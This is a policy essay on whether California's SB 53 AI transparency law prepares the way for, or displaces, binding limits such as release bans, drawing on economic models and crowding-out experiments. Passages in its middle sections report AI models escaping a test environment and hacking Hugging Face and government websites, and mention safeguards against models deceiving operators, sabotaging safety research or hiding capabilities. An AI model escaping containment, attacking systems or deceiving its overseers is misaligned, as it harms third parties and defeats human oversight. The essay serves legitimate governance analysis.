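The theory's strongest support for the groundwork claim concerns institutions. Pahle and colleagues consider monitoring essential for learning from early policies and correcting them. They also credit much of California's progress to its Air Resources Board, which had built an expert staff over decades before it took on climate policy. But the board acquired that expertise by regulating air pollution. Officials who only receive reports may learn less than those who have to enforce a limit and defend it when companies object.

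A later test of the theory has the same ambiguity. *Starting low, reaching high?* (Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle, 2020) traced two European policies through documents and interviews with 19 experts. The first was the EU's Emissions Trading System, which caps emissions and makes companies hold tradable permits for what they emit. At the start, governments lacked data on individual companies' emissions and had little experience running registries. A pilot phase beginning in 2005 quickly supplied both. A community of experts who wanted the system to work better also formed across governments, companies and campaign groups. Permit prices were low, which made the policy look affordable and also showed that it was too weak. The EU tightened it in 2009 and again in 2018.

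This is good evidence that data and trained staff can help make a policy stricter. But the EU's pilot phase already had a loose cap, and companies already needed permits to cover their emissions. The EU later tightened that cap, whereas California has no limit on AI model releases to tighten.

The EU's renewable energy directive began with something more like SB 53. In 2001 it required member states to set non-binding targets and report on their progress. The EU made the national targets binding in 2009, then dropped that requirement in 2018 but kept a binding target for the EU as a whole. It is hard to credit the reporting for the binding targets, because national subsidies were making renewable power cheaper over the same years. Leipprand and colleagues also cite a widely held view that the binding targets owed much to surprising and short-lived support from Tony Blair's government in Britain.

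Early measures can also create new obstacles. Pahle and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that Germany's renewable energy companies oppose stricter carbon pricing when it would replace the subsidies they rely on. Compliance staff and evaluators could likewise come to depend on an AI reporting regime and resist a licensing system that would replace it.

### What should happen if the claim is right

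A stricter law that follows SB 53 would not by itself prove that SB 53 prepared the way for it. To rule out cases where "one event just happened to follow another", Pahle and colleagues say one must identify a barrier, explain exactly how the earlier policy lowered it, and show that the stricter policy passed as a result.

The clearest evidence that reporting had prepared the way for a release ban would be legislators who voted no because nobody could define a dangerous capability, and later voted yes, citing a definition taken from published tests. Testimony from the agencies that read the reports would also support that conclusion, as would a bill that reuses SB 53's definitions. If legislators had opposed a ban mainly because they thought it would drive companies out of California, and changed their minds after a disaster, the reporting law would deserve little credit even if the new bill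 borrowed half its text.

The December 2026 bills came before the state's first annual summary of incidents, so they cannot be based on it. They could still draw on companies' published reports, SB 53's definitions, or incidents that became public in other ways.

The claim also needs a deadline, because otherwise a defender can always say that a legislature that has failed to act needs another year of evidence. AI keeps changing, so there will always be more to learn. Bommasani and colleagues themselves warn that policy windows do not stay open forever. They note that the United States took nearly a decade to require seat belts in new cars after Volvo introduced the modern design, and say that society has only a fraction of that time for AI.

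### Evidence without a duty to act

A report can show a danger clearly without obliging anyone to act, which weakens the claim that reporting lays the groundwork for limits. The California group saw part of this problem. "Transparency alone is insufficient", it wrote, because tobacco companies distorted public understanding even when the evidence was available, and it proposed independent verification as the remedy. Verification makes evidence more trustworthy, but legislators still have to decide to use it. The US Surgeon General had independently confirmed the link between smoking and lung cancer by 1964, yet the first regulation, two years later, was a single line of warning on the packet.

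The group also answered the charge of "transparency washing", which Zalnieriute makes too. It argued that disclosure to the public, rather than only to officials, lets journalists, researchers and campaigners hold companies to account. This is reasonable, though much of what SB 53 collects goes to the state in confidence. The group added that a government can make a concrete plan to analyse the disclosures and base later decisions on them.

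Reporting better prepares the way for limits when there is a plan for acting on the reports, and SB 53 mostly lacks one. Nebhnani argues that disclosure is a beginning only if institutions interpret the reports and act on them, for instance by checking risk assessments against independent benchmarks and ordering more tests or safeguards where needed. SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services the power to order either. A legislature could write the response into the reporting law. For example, safeguards of a stated strength could become compulsory once two developers report models that give expert-level help with biological weapons.

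## The case for stopping at transparency

Several libertarian and conservative writers on technology policy doubt that binding limits would be good, which both cases above assume. They would keep laws like SB 53 and add limits only if reports revealed a danger that companies were failing to handle. They consider a transparency law successful if it prevents a release ban.

Someone can support SB 53 because they believe it makes a ban less likely, so the substitution claim is not always an accusation. In *Governing Frontier AI*, Tran (2025) lists three opponents of the stricter SB 1047 who praised SB 53 as more balanced: the venture capitalist Martin Casado, the Harvard researcher Ben Brooks and Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked on AI in the Trump White House. Their praise doesn't show that SB 53 will delay or prevent binding limits.

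In its comment on the new law, *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the libertarian Reason Foundation argues that California could set an example if the reports reveal real patterns and help the state respond to risks. If they turn into routine filings, the failure could push legislators "toward heavier tools". This reverses the claim that transparency lays the groundwork for binding limits, because on this account limits follow when reporting fails and are less necessary when it works.

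### Tests that go out of date

The main argument for stopping at transparency is that nobody yet knows what binding limits should require. The Reason Foundation points out that the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour, so a limit set now might write the wrong test into law.

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that could become outdated. The Reason Foundation notes that the efficiency of training methods often doubles every 16 months. After four years at that rate, a developer could match a model at today's threshold with an eighth of the computing power, about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, and the law would not apply. Under a reporting law, the state would miss some reports, but a badly set threshold in a release ban could let dangerous models through or hold back harmless ones.

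Definitions are even harder for the strictest proposals. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) looks at plans to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces better AI systems. Lorica, who admits to being cautious about new regulation, asks whether the pause would cover an engineer who uses a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results. Without a clear answer, it is uncertain what the law would prohibit.

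Ball worries that early rules are hard to undo. Ball takes the dangers of AI seriously, but said on the podcast 80,000 Hours that we might "lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic" and so bring about the world we wanted to avoid. Wiblin, who hosted the interview, summarizes Ball's principle as waiting for a problem to take shape before regulating it. Ball makes an exception for transparency rules and whistleblower protections, reasoning that they would help in almost any future. Ball also does not reject frontier regulation as such. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that statutes should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses.

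The legal scholar Peter Salib answered Ball and two other critics of state AI bills while New York's original RAISE Act was awaiting the governor's decision. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, Salib (2025) accepts many of their complaints about vague terms, understaffed regulators and compliance costs, but says these complaints would apply to any law. Salib also distinguishes detailed rules, which name the precaution a company must take, from broad standards, which require only that the company act reasonably. Broad standards have advantages when nobody yet knows the best precautions.

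This seems right, and it considerably narrows the argument about wrong tests. New York's original ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" set no test that could go out of date. This left developers uncertain, because they might not learn what counted as unreasonable until a court decided. Opponents of limits can fairly object to that uncertainty, but that is different from objecting that the law would lock in the wrong measure.

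### Reputation and liability

Defenders of stopping at transparency expect disclosure to make developers more careful, because developers want to protect their reputations and avoid liability. If disclosure alone does this, binding limits may add costs without adding much safety.

Reputation works if customers, investors or prospective employees read the reports, or news coverage of them, and punish careless companies. Evidence from greenhouse gas reporting suggests that disclosure can lead some companies to cut emissions, but readers can compare tonnes of carbon between plants much more easily than they can compare safety plans.

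Published safety plans can help courts decide whether a developer was negligent. Suppose a model helps someone break into a hospital's network and the hospital sues the developer. The hospital must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult if nobody outside the industry knows what careful developers do. If several rivals have published a safeguard that the developer left out, the court can compare its practices with theirs. Discussing SB 1047 on the Lawfare podcast, Ball said that published safety plans were a good idea in general and helped clarify what "reasonable care" would mean.

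SB 1047 would have combined published plans with liability for catastrophic harm. SB 53 kept the plans but not the liability, so a victim would have to rely on ordinary negligence law. Published plans could lower the standard of care under that law, because if every developer promises little, a defendant can argue that it followed industry practice.

The policy researcher Anton Leicht doubts that lawsuits would restrain frontier developers much in any case. In The Dispatch's *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, he argues that people who expect their next model to transform the world, and to make them far richer, will not worry much about a lawsuit years later. Lawsuits also come after the harm. Leicht was criticizing SB 813, a California bill that would have protected developers from tort claims if they met standards set by licensed private organizations, an approach that Ball has also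 promoted. He feared that this would let lawmakers "grow complacent", which is the reassurance argument applied to private oversight.

Leicht's point about motives is speculative. Developers also have customers and insurers, and even companies that expect to transform the world hire lawyers to limit their legal risk. But the largest harms covered by SB 53 could exceed what a company can pay, and the threat of damages is weakest in those cases.

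### What developers have done under SB 53

SB 53 probably changed the least at companies that already published a lot. Tran notes that it turned voluntary practices at Anthropic and a few other companies into legal duties, and extended them to companies with poorer records, such as Elon Musk's xAI, which had been criticized for opaque safety testing. The best evidence that the law works would be better testing at companies like xAI after January 2026 than before, since new documents on their websites would show only that they were publishing.

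The evidence so far is thin, and Zhu's comparison of framework versions covered too few revisions to add much. The most detailed public case concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that it was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The framework called for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its operators, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI had broken a promise that SB 53 made enforceable.

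OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently over long periods. It also said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

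Critics disputed both parts of OpenAI's answer. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release. It also argued that the company could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already led global benchmarks for autonomous tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

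The episode supports part of the case for disclosure. Without a published framework and safety report, the Midas Project would have had little to compare, and OpenAI would have had no need to explain itself. But the scrutiny came after the release, and OpenAI defended its decision instead of adding the safeguards. OpenAI had also written the promise, interpreted it and chosen the tests that decided whether the promise applied. A prosecutor would have to challenge the company on each of these points. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

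California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to Nolan, and no fine or lawsuit over the release appears to have become public since. The lack of public action is hard to interpret, because the office may have looked into the matter and found no violation. The case does fit a prediction by ARI, an advocacy group that favours stronger rules. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

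Developers have sometimes held back, but it is hard to credit SB 53 for this. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some internal work on its model Astra until it could install stronger security controls. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the pause came after the model reached a critical cyber threshold, and less than a month after OpenAI learned that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The company had good reasons to be careful whether or not it had to publish a framework. It also had a framework before SB 53, so even if a public threshold made the danger harder to ignore, that would not show that the law caused the pause.

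SB 53's first year offers little direct evidence that disclosure alone changes companies' conduct. That doesn't prove disclosure fails, because outsiders hear about alleged breaches but seldom about a release that a company quietly delayed to comply with its framework.

### Waiting for reports to show a need

The Reason Foundation praised SB 53 for building rules around "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". By autumn 2026, some of those hypothetical harms had occurred. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) describe company experiments that led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. They conclude that policymakers should oversee how companies develop and test models, because all of this happened before the models were available to the public.

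The public learned of the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI's own disclosure, not through the reporting system. Pho found that SB 53 did not cover the attack. Europe had a similar gap. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. OpenAI did not report it to the European authorities, perhaps because it was unclear what the reporting duty covered. Lawmakers who wait for official reports to reveal a need may wait a long time if the duty to report leaves out incidents like these.

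A wider reporting duty, which a defender of stopping at transparency could propose, would fix the missing reports but not the weak safeguards that let the models escape. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to go beyond reporting and require monitoring of models during training and testing, along with stronger cybersecurity. These would be rules about conduct, though they fall well short of a release ban.

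Opponents of heavier rules have reason to be suspicious of such a request. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he said the protections might also be necessary. The danger to start-ups is limited while the heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but a later legislature could lower that figure.

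The Reason Foundation advised waiting for a demonstrated need but did not say how many incidents, or how serious, would justify a limit. Without a threshold, a supporter of waiting can call any incident too small, much as a defender of the groundwork claim can always ask for another year of evidence.

### Who still holds the view

Juan Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute still argued for light rules after the incidents. He welcomed the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made with the White House as "in many ways a positive step" toward self-regulation (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). After the midterm elections, he again urged light-touch legislation, and expected the threat of a presidential veto to restrain a Congress that wanted to go further (Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible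 Approach*).

Two writers at the American Enterprise Institute take a less absolute position. In an October 2026 comparison of the California, New York and Illinois laws, John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Someone who wants limits later could agree with him. His colleague Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models. This approach would spread responsibility more widely, but it does not rule out limits on developers.

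The Reason Foundation commented soon after SB 53 was signed. Its magazine, *Reason*, was still hostile to new rules the following June, judging by the headline of *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026). But that article appeared a month before the Hugging Face attack.

Ball's position is less clear. Ball made the arguments for waiting before June 2026, when Ball announced in Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* a move to the company to build a frontier policy team. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, reported that Ball would lead the team. Ball therefore now has a professional interest in how governments regulate OpenAI, and the company's August request for stronger rules does not show what Ball personally thinks. Ball also advised on the Carnegie report, which concluded that SB 53 should not be the last step,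 but advisers do not necessarily endorse every conclusion.

Some people who want more than transparency have also worried about badly made rules. Mowshowitz, who thinks SB 53 was too weak from the start, endorsed a California bill in December 2026 that could slow AI development directly. But Mowshowitz wrote that the risk of poor or overly aggressive implementation would have ruled out an endorsement a year earlier. Mowshowitz still expects good objections to the bill's main provisions, but now thinks waiting is the greater risk.

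## How a weak rule can change the chance of a strict one

Since the 1990s, economists have modelled how a polluting industry can avoid a strict law by doing part of what the law would require. These models concern chemicals and carbon, but they help identify when a law like SB 53 would raise or lower the chance of a release ban.

### Making a campaign not worth its cost

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents a model, set out at length in a 1998 working paper, in which companies first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Citizens see the cut and decide whether to organize for a law. Organizing has a fixed cost, because people must learn how the pollution affects them and agree on what to ask for. If they organize, both sides spend money on lobbying, and that spending determines how strict the law is.

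Citizens value a legally required cut less than an equal voluntary one, because they have to campaign for the law. Companies can take advantage of this by offering a cut smaller than the law would require but large enough that nobody bothers to campaign. This is called forestalling, which means acting first so that others stop pressing for a stricter law.

Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, give a simpler version with an explicit condition. Suppose a strict law would cut pollution by M, the industry has already cut it by V, a campaign costs k, and a campaign succeeds with probability p. Campaigning brings an expected gain of p × (M − V), so campaigners stay at home if

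p × (M − V) ≤ k, which is the same as V ≥ M − k/p.

With M = 0.5, k = 0.17 and p = 0.9, a voluntary cut of about 0.31 is enough to prevent a campaign. In this model the industry's cost is the square of the cut, so the voluntary cut costs it about 0.10. If it did nothing and faced a campaign, its expected cost would be 0.9 × 0.25, or about 0.23.

The public gets less protection, because the expected cut falls from 0.45 to 0.31. But the campaigners would have spent 0.17 to get the larger cut, leaving them a net 0.28, so they are slightly better off with the industry's offer.

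Maxwell and colleagues prove more generally that when companies forestall a law by making voluntary cuts, both companies and citizens are better off than in a lobbying fight without such cuts. This holds if one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's works. Citizens can still campaign after the companies have acted, and would then start from a cleaner position, so they give up the campaign only if the cuts are good enough.

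I would be careful about applying this to AI.

In the model, the people who suffer from the pollution also share the cost of the campaign. But a few advocacy groups and donors pay for campaigns on AI, while a catastrophe would hurt many people who paid nothing. For those people, the fall from 0.45 to 0.31 is a loss with no savings to offset it. The model also assumes that citizens know what the voluntary cut is worth. If a safety framework appears to be worth 0.31 but delivers 0.05, campaigners don't act and end up much worse off than if they had. The proof does not cover this case, which Edelman's theory of symbolic reassurance describes.

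Maxwell and colleagues find that, even without deception, lobbying produces weaker rules than would be best for society, because citizens outnumber companies and so have more trouble getting everyone to contribute. Forestalling can move the result closer to the best level or further from it. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, conclude that the effect on welfare depends on which policy instruments the regulator has.

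A stronger threat of regulation does not always produce more restraint. Suppose a campaign costs only 0.05. If it has a 15% chance of success, the industry can prevent it at little cost with a cut of 0.17. At 50%, prevention would take a cut of 0.40, which costs 0.16, so the industry would rather do nothing and accept an expected cost of 0.125. At 90%, a cut again costs less than doing nothing. Lyon and Maxwell suggest that voluntary action may therefore come in two bursts, early and late in the life of an issue. If so, a lull in companies' promises could mean that the threat of regulation has grown.

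### Disclosure as a help to campaigners

A transparency law can change how hard it is to campaign for stricter rules, as well as how much protection people already have. Maxwell and colleagues apply their model to the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of factories' chemical releases that first published figures in 1989. They argue that the inventory made organizing easier and so increased the threat of regulation. Releases of 17 chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, and releases per dollar of output were lower in states where a larger share of people belonged to conservation groups. But there are no comparable data from before the inventory, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to disclosure.

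Suppose that in the earlier example a transparency law provides protection worth 0.32, just enough to stop a campaign that costs 0.17. If the published reports also reduce the campaign's cost to 0.15, campaigning becomes worthwhile again, because its expected gain is 0.9 × 0.18 = 0.162. To prevent the campaign, the industry would have to raise its total restraint to about 0.33. Disclosure would then lead either to a campaign for a strict law or to more voluntary restraint.

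A weak government programme can also increase opposition to a strict law before the programme exists. Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, study programmes that offer companies technical help and good publicity for meeting environmental goals. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation*, 2003), Lyon explains that an industry will spend more to defeat a strict proposal if it expects such a programme to follow the defeat. President Clinton's administration, for instance, turned to subsidies and voluntary programmes after its proposed energy tax failed in 1993.

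This argument does not fit SB 53 well. The programmes Lyon describes were modest subsidies, so companies that defeated the stricter measure avoided its burden and also received the subsidy. A transparency law imposes a cost, which slightly reduces what a developer gains by defeating a release ban. The argument would apply if developers thought the public trust the law brought them was worth more than the cost of compliance.

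Lyon also describes two ways early action can help a strict rule. One is by showing that the rule is affordable. In 1988 DuPont volunteered to stop making chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, by 1999. Two years later governments amended the Montreal Protocol to phase them out by 2000. DuPont led in developing substitutes and stood to profit. An AI developer's reports could have a similar effect if they showed that a strong safeguard cost little.

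The other way is to reward early action only if a strict rule follows. President George W. Bush's administration promised companies credit for early emissions cuts if mandatory limits ever came. The credits would be worthless without limits, so companies that earned them had a reason to want limits. SB 53 offers nothing comparable, though a legislature could promise developers with good safety records quicker approval under a future licensing law.

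Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, model a contest among firms, activists and a regulator, and find that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. Activist pressure on firms, such as a boycott, benefits activists when no regulator is active, but when one is, it benefits firms and harms activists, because firms regulate themselves to avoid public regulation. By analogy, pressing AI companies for better safety frameworks makes more sense when the legislature is deadlocked than when it is ready to act.

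### First steps that create allies or opponents

Economists who studied the end of communism in Eastern Europe argued over whether governments should introduce market reforms all at once or in stages. Dewatripont and Roland (1995) model this choice in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, assuming that nobody knows in advance how well the reforms will work or who will gain. They find that gradual packages may be easier to start, and that governments should order the steps so that each creates supporters for the next. In their earlier discussion paper, they also say that gradual reform may be harder to reverse because it encourages investment.

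Going gradually is appealing partly because people can learn from the first step. Suppose legislators think a release ban has a 40% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 60% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Its expected value is −2, so they reject it. Now suppose a reporting law does 1 unit of harm but reveals which outcome the ban would have. Starting with reports, and passing the ban only if it would do good, has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 and raises the chance of a ban from zero to 40%.

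With the odds reversed, the ban has an expected value of +2, and legislators would pass it immediately if reporting first were not an option. Reporting first is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, so they prefer it, and the chance of a ban falls from 100% to 60%. Gathering evidence can therefore make limits more likely where legislators lean against them and less likely where they lean in favour. Legislators who lean in favour may still be making a good decision by gathering evidence first, provided that waiting does little harm.

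Hellman (1998), in *Winners Take All*, presents the main challenge to reform in stages. He found that the more serious obstruction came from people who had profited from the first steps. Many had expected it to come from voters, because reform would hurt them before it helped them. Voters did throw out reforming governments, but the reforms mostly survived. Some managers of state enterprises, by contrast, bought oil and gas at subsidized prices and sold them abroad at world prices. They could do this only while trade was free and domestic prices were still controlled, so they had reason to block the freeing of prices. Hellman called the result a "partial reform equilibrium".

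The economic record fits this account. By 1994 output had fallen by about 19% in the countries that reformed most thoroughly and 28% in those that reformed least. In the two groups between them, it had fallen by 35% and 43%. Inequality also rose most in those middle groups. Hellman acknowledges that the link between uneven reform and inequality does not show that one caused the other.

SB 53 would follow Dewatripont and Roland's pattern if the people who benefit from it would also gain from a release ban, and Hellman's if they would lose. Independent evaluators would gain if the ban required more testing. Hellman's mechanism requires SB 53 to give someone an advantage that a ban would take away. Large developers' opposition to a ban is not enough, because they would oppose it even without SB 53. A developer that used its compliance with SB 53 to win cautious customers, then spent the profits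 lobbying against a ban, would fit better.

There is also a case for skipping the first step. Roland explains in *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies* that supporters of rapid reform stress using policy windows while they are open. *Economic reforms and political constraints* presents a model in which interest groups can veto reforms and nobody can make binding promises about later steps. In that model, only far-reaching reforms have any chance of succeeding, even if they are costly.

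### How much time is available

All these models leave open how long a weak law delays a strict one and how much it raises the strict law's chance of passing afterwards. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a strict law has a 10% chance of passing each year if there is no transparency law. With a transparency law, the chance is zero for two years, while legislators wait for reports, and 20% a year after that.

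| Years available | Chance of a strict law without the transparency law | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 0% |
| 3 | 27% | 20% |
| 4 | 34% | 36% |
| 5 | 41% | 49% |
| 10 | 65% | 83% |

The five-year figures come from the chance that no strict law passes in that time. Without the transparency law, that chance is 0.9^5, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance of success. With it, legislators might act in only three of the five years, so the chance of failure is 0.8^3, or 51%, which leaves a 49% chance of success.

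In the example, the transparency law lowers the chance of a strict law within three years but raises it within five. Two people who accept all the numbers could therefore still disagree about the transparency law if one expects dangerous AI capabilities in three years and the other in five. Someone who considers both dates equally likely should be almost indifferent, since the average chance of a strict law is about 34% with or without the transparency law.

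The break-even point is about 3.8 years, but it changes a lot with the assumptions. If the transparency law raises the later yearly chance of a strict law only to 12%, the break-even point moves to about 11 years. If the yearly chance stays at 10%, the delay is never made up.

The chance of having a strict law by a deadline also doesn't reflect how long that law has been in force. In the example, if a law takes effect the year after it passes, the average over the first five years is 0.9 years of strict protection without the transparency law and less than 0.6 with it. The totals become equal only after about eight years. If serious harm could come in any year, early limits therefore matter more than the table suggests.

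### What disclosure is worth by itself

A transparency law may also prevent some harm directly. Suppose strict limits would remove a share b of the expected harm and disclosure alone would remove a share t. Let q0 be the chance of getting strict limits without the transparency law, and q1 the chance with it. Accepting the transparency law is better if

q1 × b + (1 − q1) × t > q0 × b.

If b = 0.6, t = 0.1 and q0 = 0.3, then q1 must exceed 0.16. With these values, the transparency law could cut the chance of strict limits almost in half and still be worth having.

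This can reverse the three-year result. With the table's chances and the same b and t, rejecting the transparency law removes about 16% of the expected harm, while accepting it removes 20%. But the answer depends heavily on t, the share of harm that disclosure alone removes. If t is less than about 5%, rejecting the law is better in the three-year case. SB 53's first year gives little evidence on whether t is 10% or 1%.

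The quality of the eventual limits matters too. This example again assumes that q0 = 0.3 and that limits passed without a transparency law would remove 60% of the harm. If several years of reports led to better limits that removed 70%, the transparency law would do more good than harm as long as q1 exceeded 0.13. If legislators instead copied developers' weak thresholds and the limits removed just 40%, q1 would have to exceed 0.27, so the law could reduce the chance of strict limits only slightly before it did more harm than good. That reduction would depend partly on whether mild measures make people less willing to support strict ones, which *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* tests with voters, activists and officials.

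## Experiments on whether mild measures reduce support for strict ones

Crowding out occurs when the presence of a milder measure reduces support for a strict one. Researchers have looked for it mostly in environmental policy. Two sets of experiments found substantial crowding out, but others, built around real companies and a real referendum, found little or none. None of the experiments tested a law like SB 53.

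### Voluntary programmes and demand for bans

Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz of Stanford ran the first set of experiments for *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* They asked people whether the government should adopt a strict rule, described a voluntary step by the industry, and then asked again. One question was whether to ban the sale of bluefin tuna. After respondents answered, the researchers asked them to imagine that all tuna companies, or only half, had agreed not to fish in 40% (or 20%) of the waters where the fish live. The other five issues were a 60-mile-per-gallon standard for new cars and bans on genetically modified foods, plastic food packaging, neonicotinoid insecticides (which may kill bees), and wind turbines in places where they endanger birds.

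The table gives the change in support, on a scale from 0 to 100, for three of the groups surveyed. Each respondent considered three issues, and the ranges cover the averages for the first, second and third issues.

| Group | Respondents | All companies join a stronger programme | All companies join a weaker programme | Half of companies join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group (2013) | 2,374 | −20 to −21 | −13 to −16 | −1 to −3 |
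| Signers of an online climate petition (2014) | 1,722 | −17 to −19 | −10 to −13 | −1 to +1 |
| Government officials (2015) | 923 | −11 to −12 | −7 to −10 | −2 to +1 |

Support for a law hardly changed when half the industry stayed out. A second survey, of 608 officials, tested smaller differences in participation. Support fell by 4 or 5 points when 75% of companies joined, by 7 to 11 points when 95% did, and by 12 to 16 points when all did, so it fell less if even a few companies stayed out.

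A fall in support can be reasonable. If every new car will get 50 miles per gallon anyway, a rule requiring 60 achieves less, and a sensible person might decide it is no longer worth the cost. The models of forestalling assume that citizens reason this way. Activists did so to some extent, since a stronger programme reduced their support by a further 4 to 8 points. But support for strict rules also fell in a sample of 1,708 members of the public, and Malhotra and colleagues report that the public did not distinguish strong programmes from weak ones. That is closer to Edelman's account, in which people respond to the sign that someone has acted.

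One of the six programmes was a form of disclosure, in which food companies would label genetically modified foods. The strict alternative was to ban those foods. This programme is the closest of the six to a transparency law, because a label doesn't make the food any safer. But the averages in the table combine it with the other five, in which companies changed their practices, and the second survey of officials left it out.

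Asking the same question twice may hint that a changed answer is expected. To check this, Malhotra and colleagues ran two further experiments in 2018, with about 2,000 people each, in which some respondents never saw the first question. The effects were about the same. This doesn't address another problem with the wording, which told people to assume that companies would keep their promises, something people can doubt outside a survey.

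### A painless alternative to a carbon tax

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities ran six experiments on "nudges", policies that steer people's choices without restricting them. The main nudge required electricity companies to enrol customers in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. The strict measure was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Participants imagined they were policymakers. Some could adopt the tax or do nothing, while others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither.

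Fewer people chose the tax when a nudge was also available, even though they could choose both. In the first experiment, with 201 people, support for the tax fell from 70% to 55%. In a repeat with 800 people, support fell from 72% to 63%, and from 46% to 38% when the description stressed how much the tax would cost. Neither difference in the repeat was statistically significant by the usual standard, but each comparison used groups of about 200 people, which are too small to reliably detect gaps of less than 13 or 14 points. Across all the environmental experiments, support fell by an average of about 0.3 standard deviations, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

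Another experiment ruled out the possibility that people simply dislike adopting two policies at once. The green energy nudge cut support for the carbon tax from 45% to 26%, but support stayed at 44% when the second policy was a nudge to save for retirement. People apparently treated the green energy nudge as a solution to the problem the tax was meant to solve.

The researchers also varied the order of the decisions, which is closer to what happens when a legislature passes a mild law and takes up a strict one later. About 61% supported the tax when they decided on it first, and 43% did when they decided on the nudge first. Deciding on the tax first made no difference to support for the nudge. The drop in support for the tax was similar among 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy. In that group, 76% supported the tax when it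 came first and 59% when the nudge did.

The last experiment tested whether telling people how little the nudge would achieve could prevent crowding out. Support for the carbon tax was 70% when people considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. A third group also considered the nudge first, but learned that its total effect was small and that most carbon emissions come from other sources. In this group, 72% supported the tax, so the crowding out had disappeared. Support for the nudge was only slightly lower (79%, compared with 82% without the extra information). Telling people that the government could use the carbon tax to lower other taxes worked equally well.

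For SB 53, this suggests that how supporters describe the law matters. The Carnegie Endowment's defence of it said that the law should not be the final chapter, which is the kind of candour that worked in the experiment. A governor who signs a transparency bill and announces that the state has made AI safe would do the opposite. But participants heard the correction moments before they answered, and nobody argued the other side. In a real debate, opponents of a release ban have a strong incentive to tell legislators that the existing law is enough.

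### Replications and contrary results

The case for crowding out weakened when researchers used real companies. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) describes two experiments with more than 2,800 people, selected to represent the US population. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, and refers to companies' efforts in those areas.) The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to hunt through the data for a result.

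In the first experiment, some participants read about Coca-Cola's real pledges on plastic waste before giving their views on bills that would put a refundable deposit on bottles. Reading about the pledges made no significant difference to support for the bills. Participants who read them saw Coca-Cola as more moral and credible, but this didn't make the company more persuasive when it took a position on a bill.

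Kim and colleagues designed their second experiment to make crowding out more likely to appear. They chose neonicotinoids, an unfamiliar subject on which Malhotra's team had found the largest effect, and told participants about Walmart's efforts to protect bees, backed by the environmental group Friends of the Earth. They also gave arguments against regulation so that participants wouldn't feel awkward about opposing it. Support for regulation still rose by about 3 points out of 100.

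Participants' answers suggest that the effect was so small because two reactions roughly cancelled out. Reading about Walmart's efforts made participants think the problem was already being fixed, and people who thought so supported regulation less. It also made them think Walmart was less likely to fight a new law, and people who thought that supported regulation more. AI companies' safety work could easily have both effects, particularly when a company such as OpenAI asks California for stronger rules.

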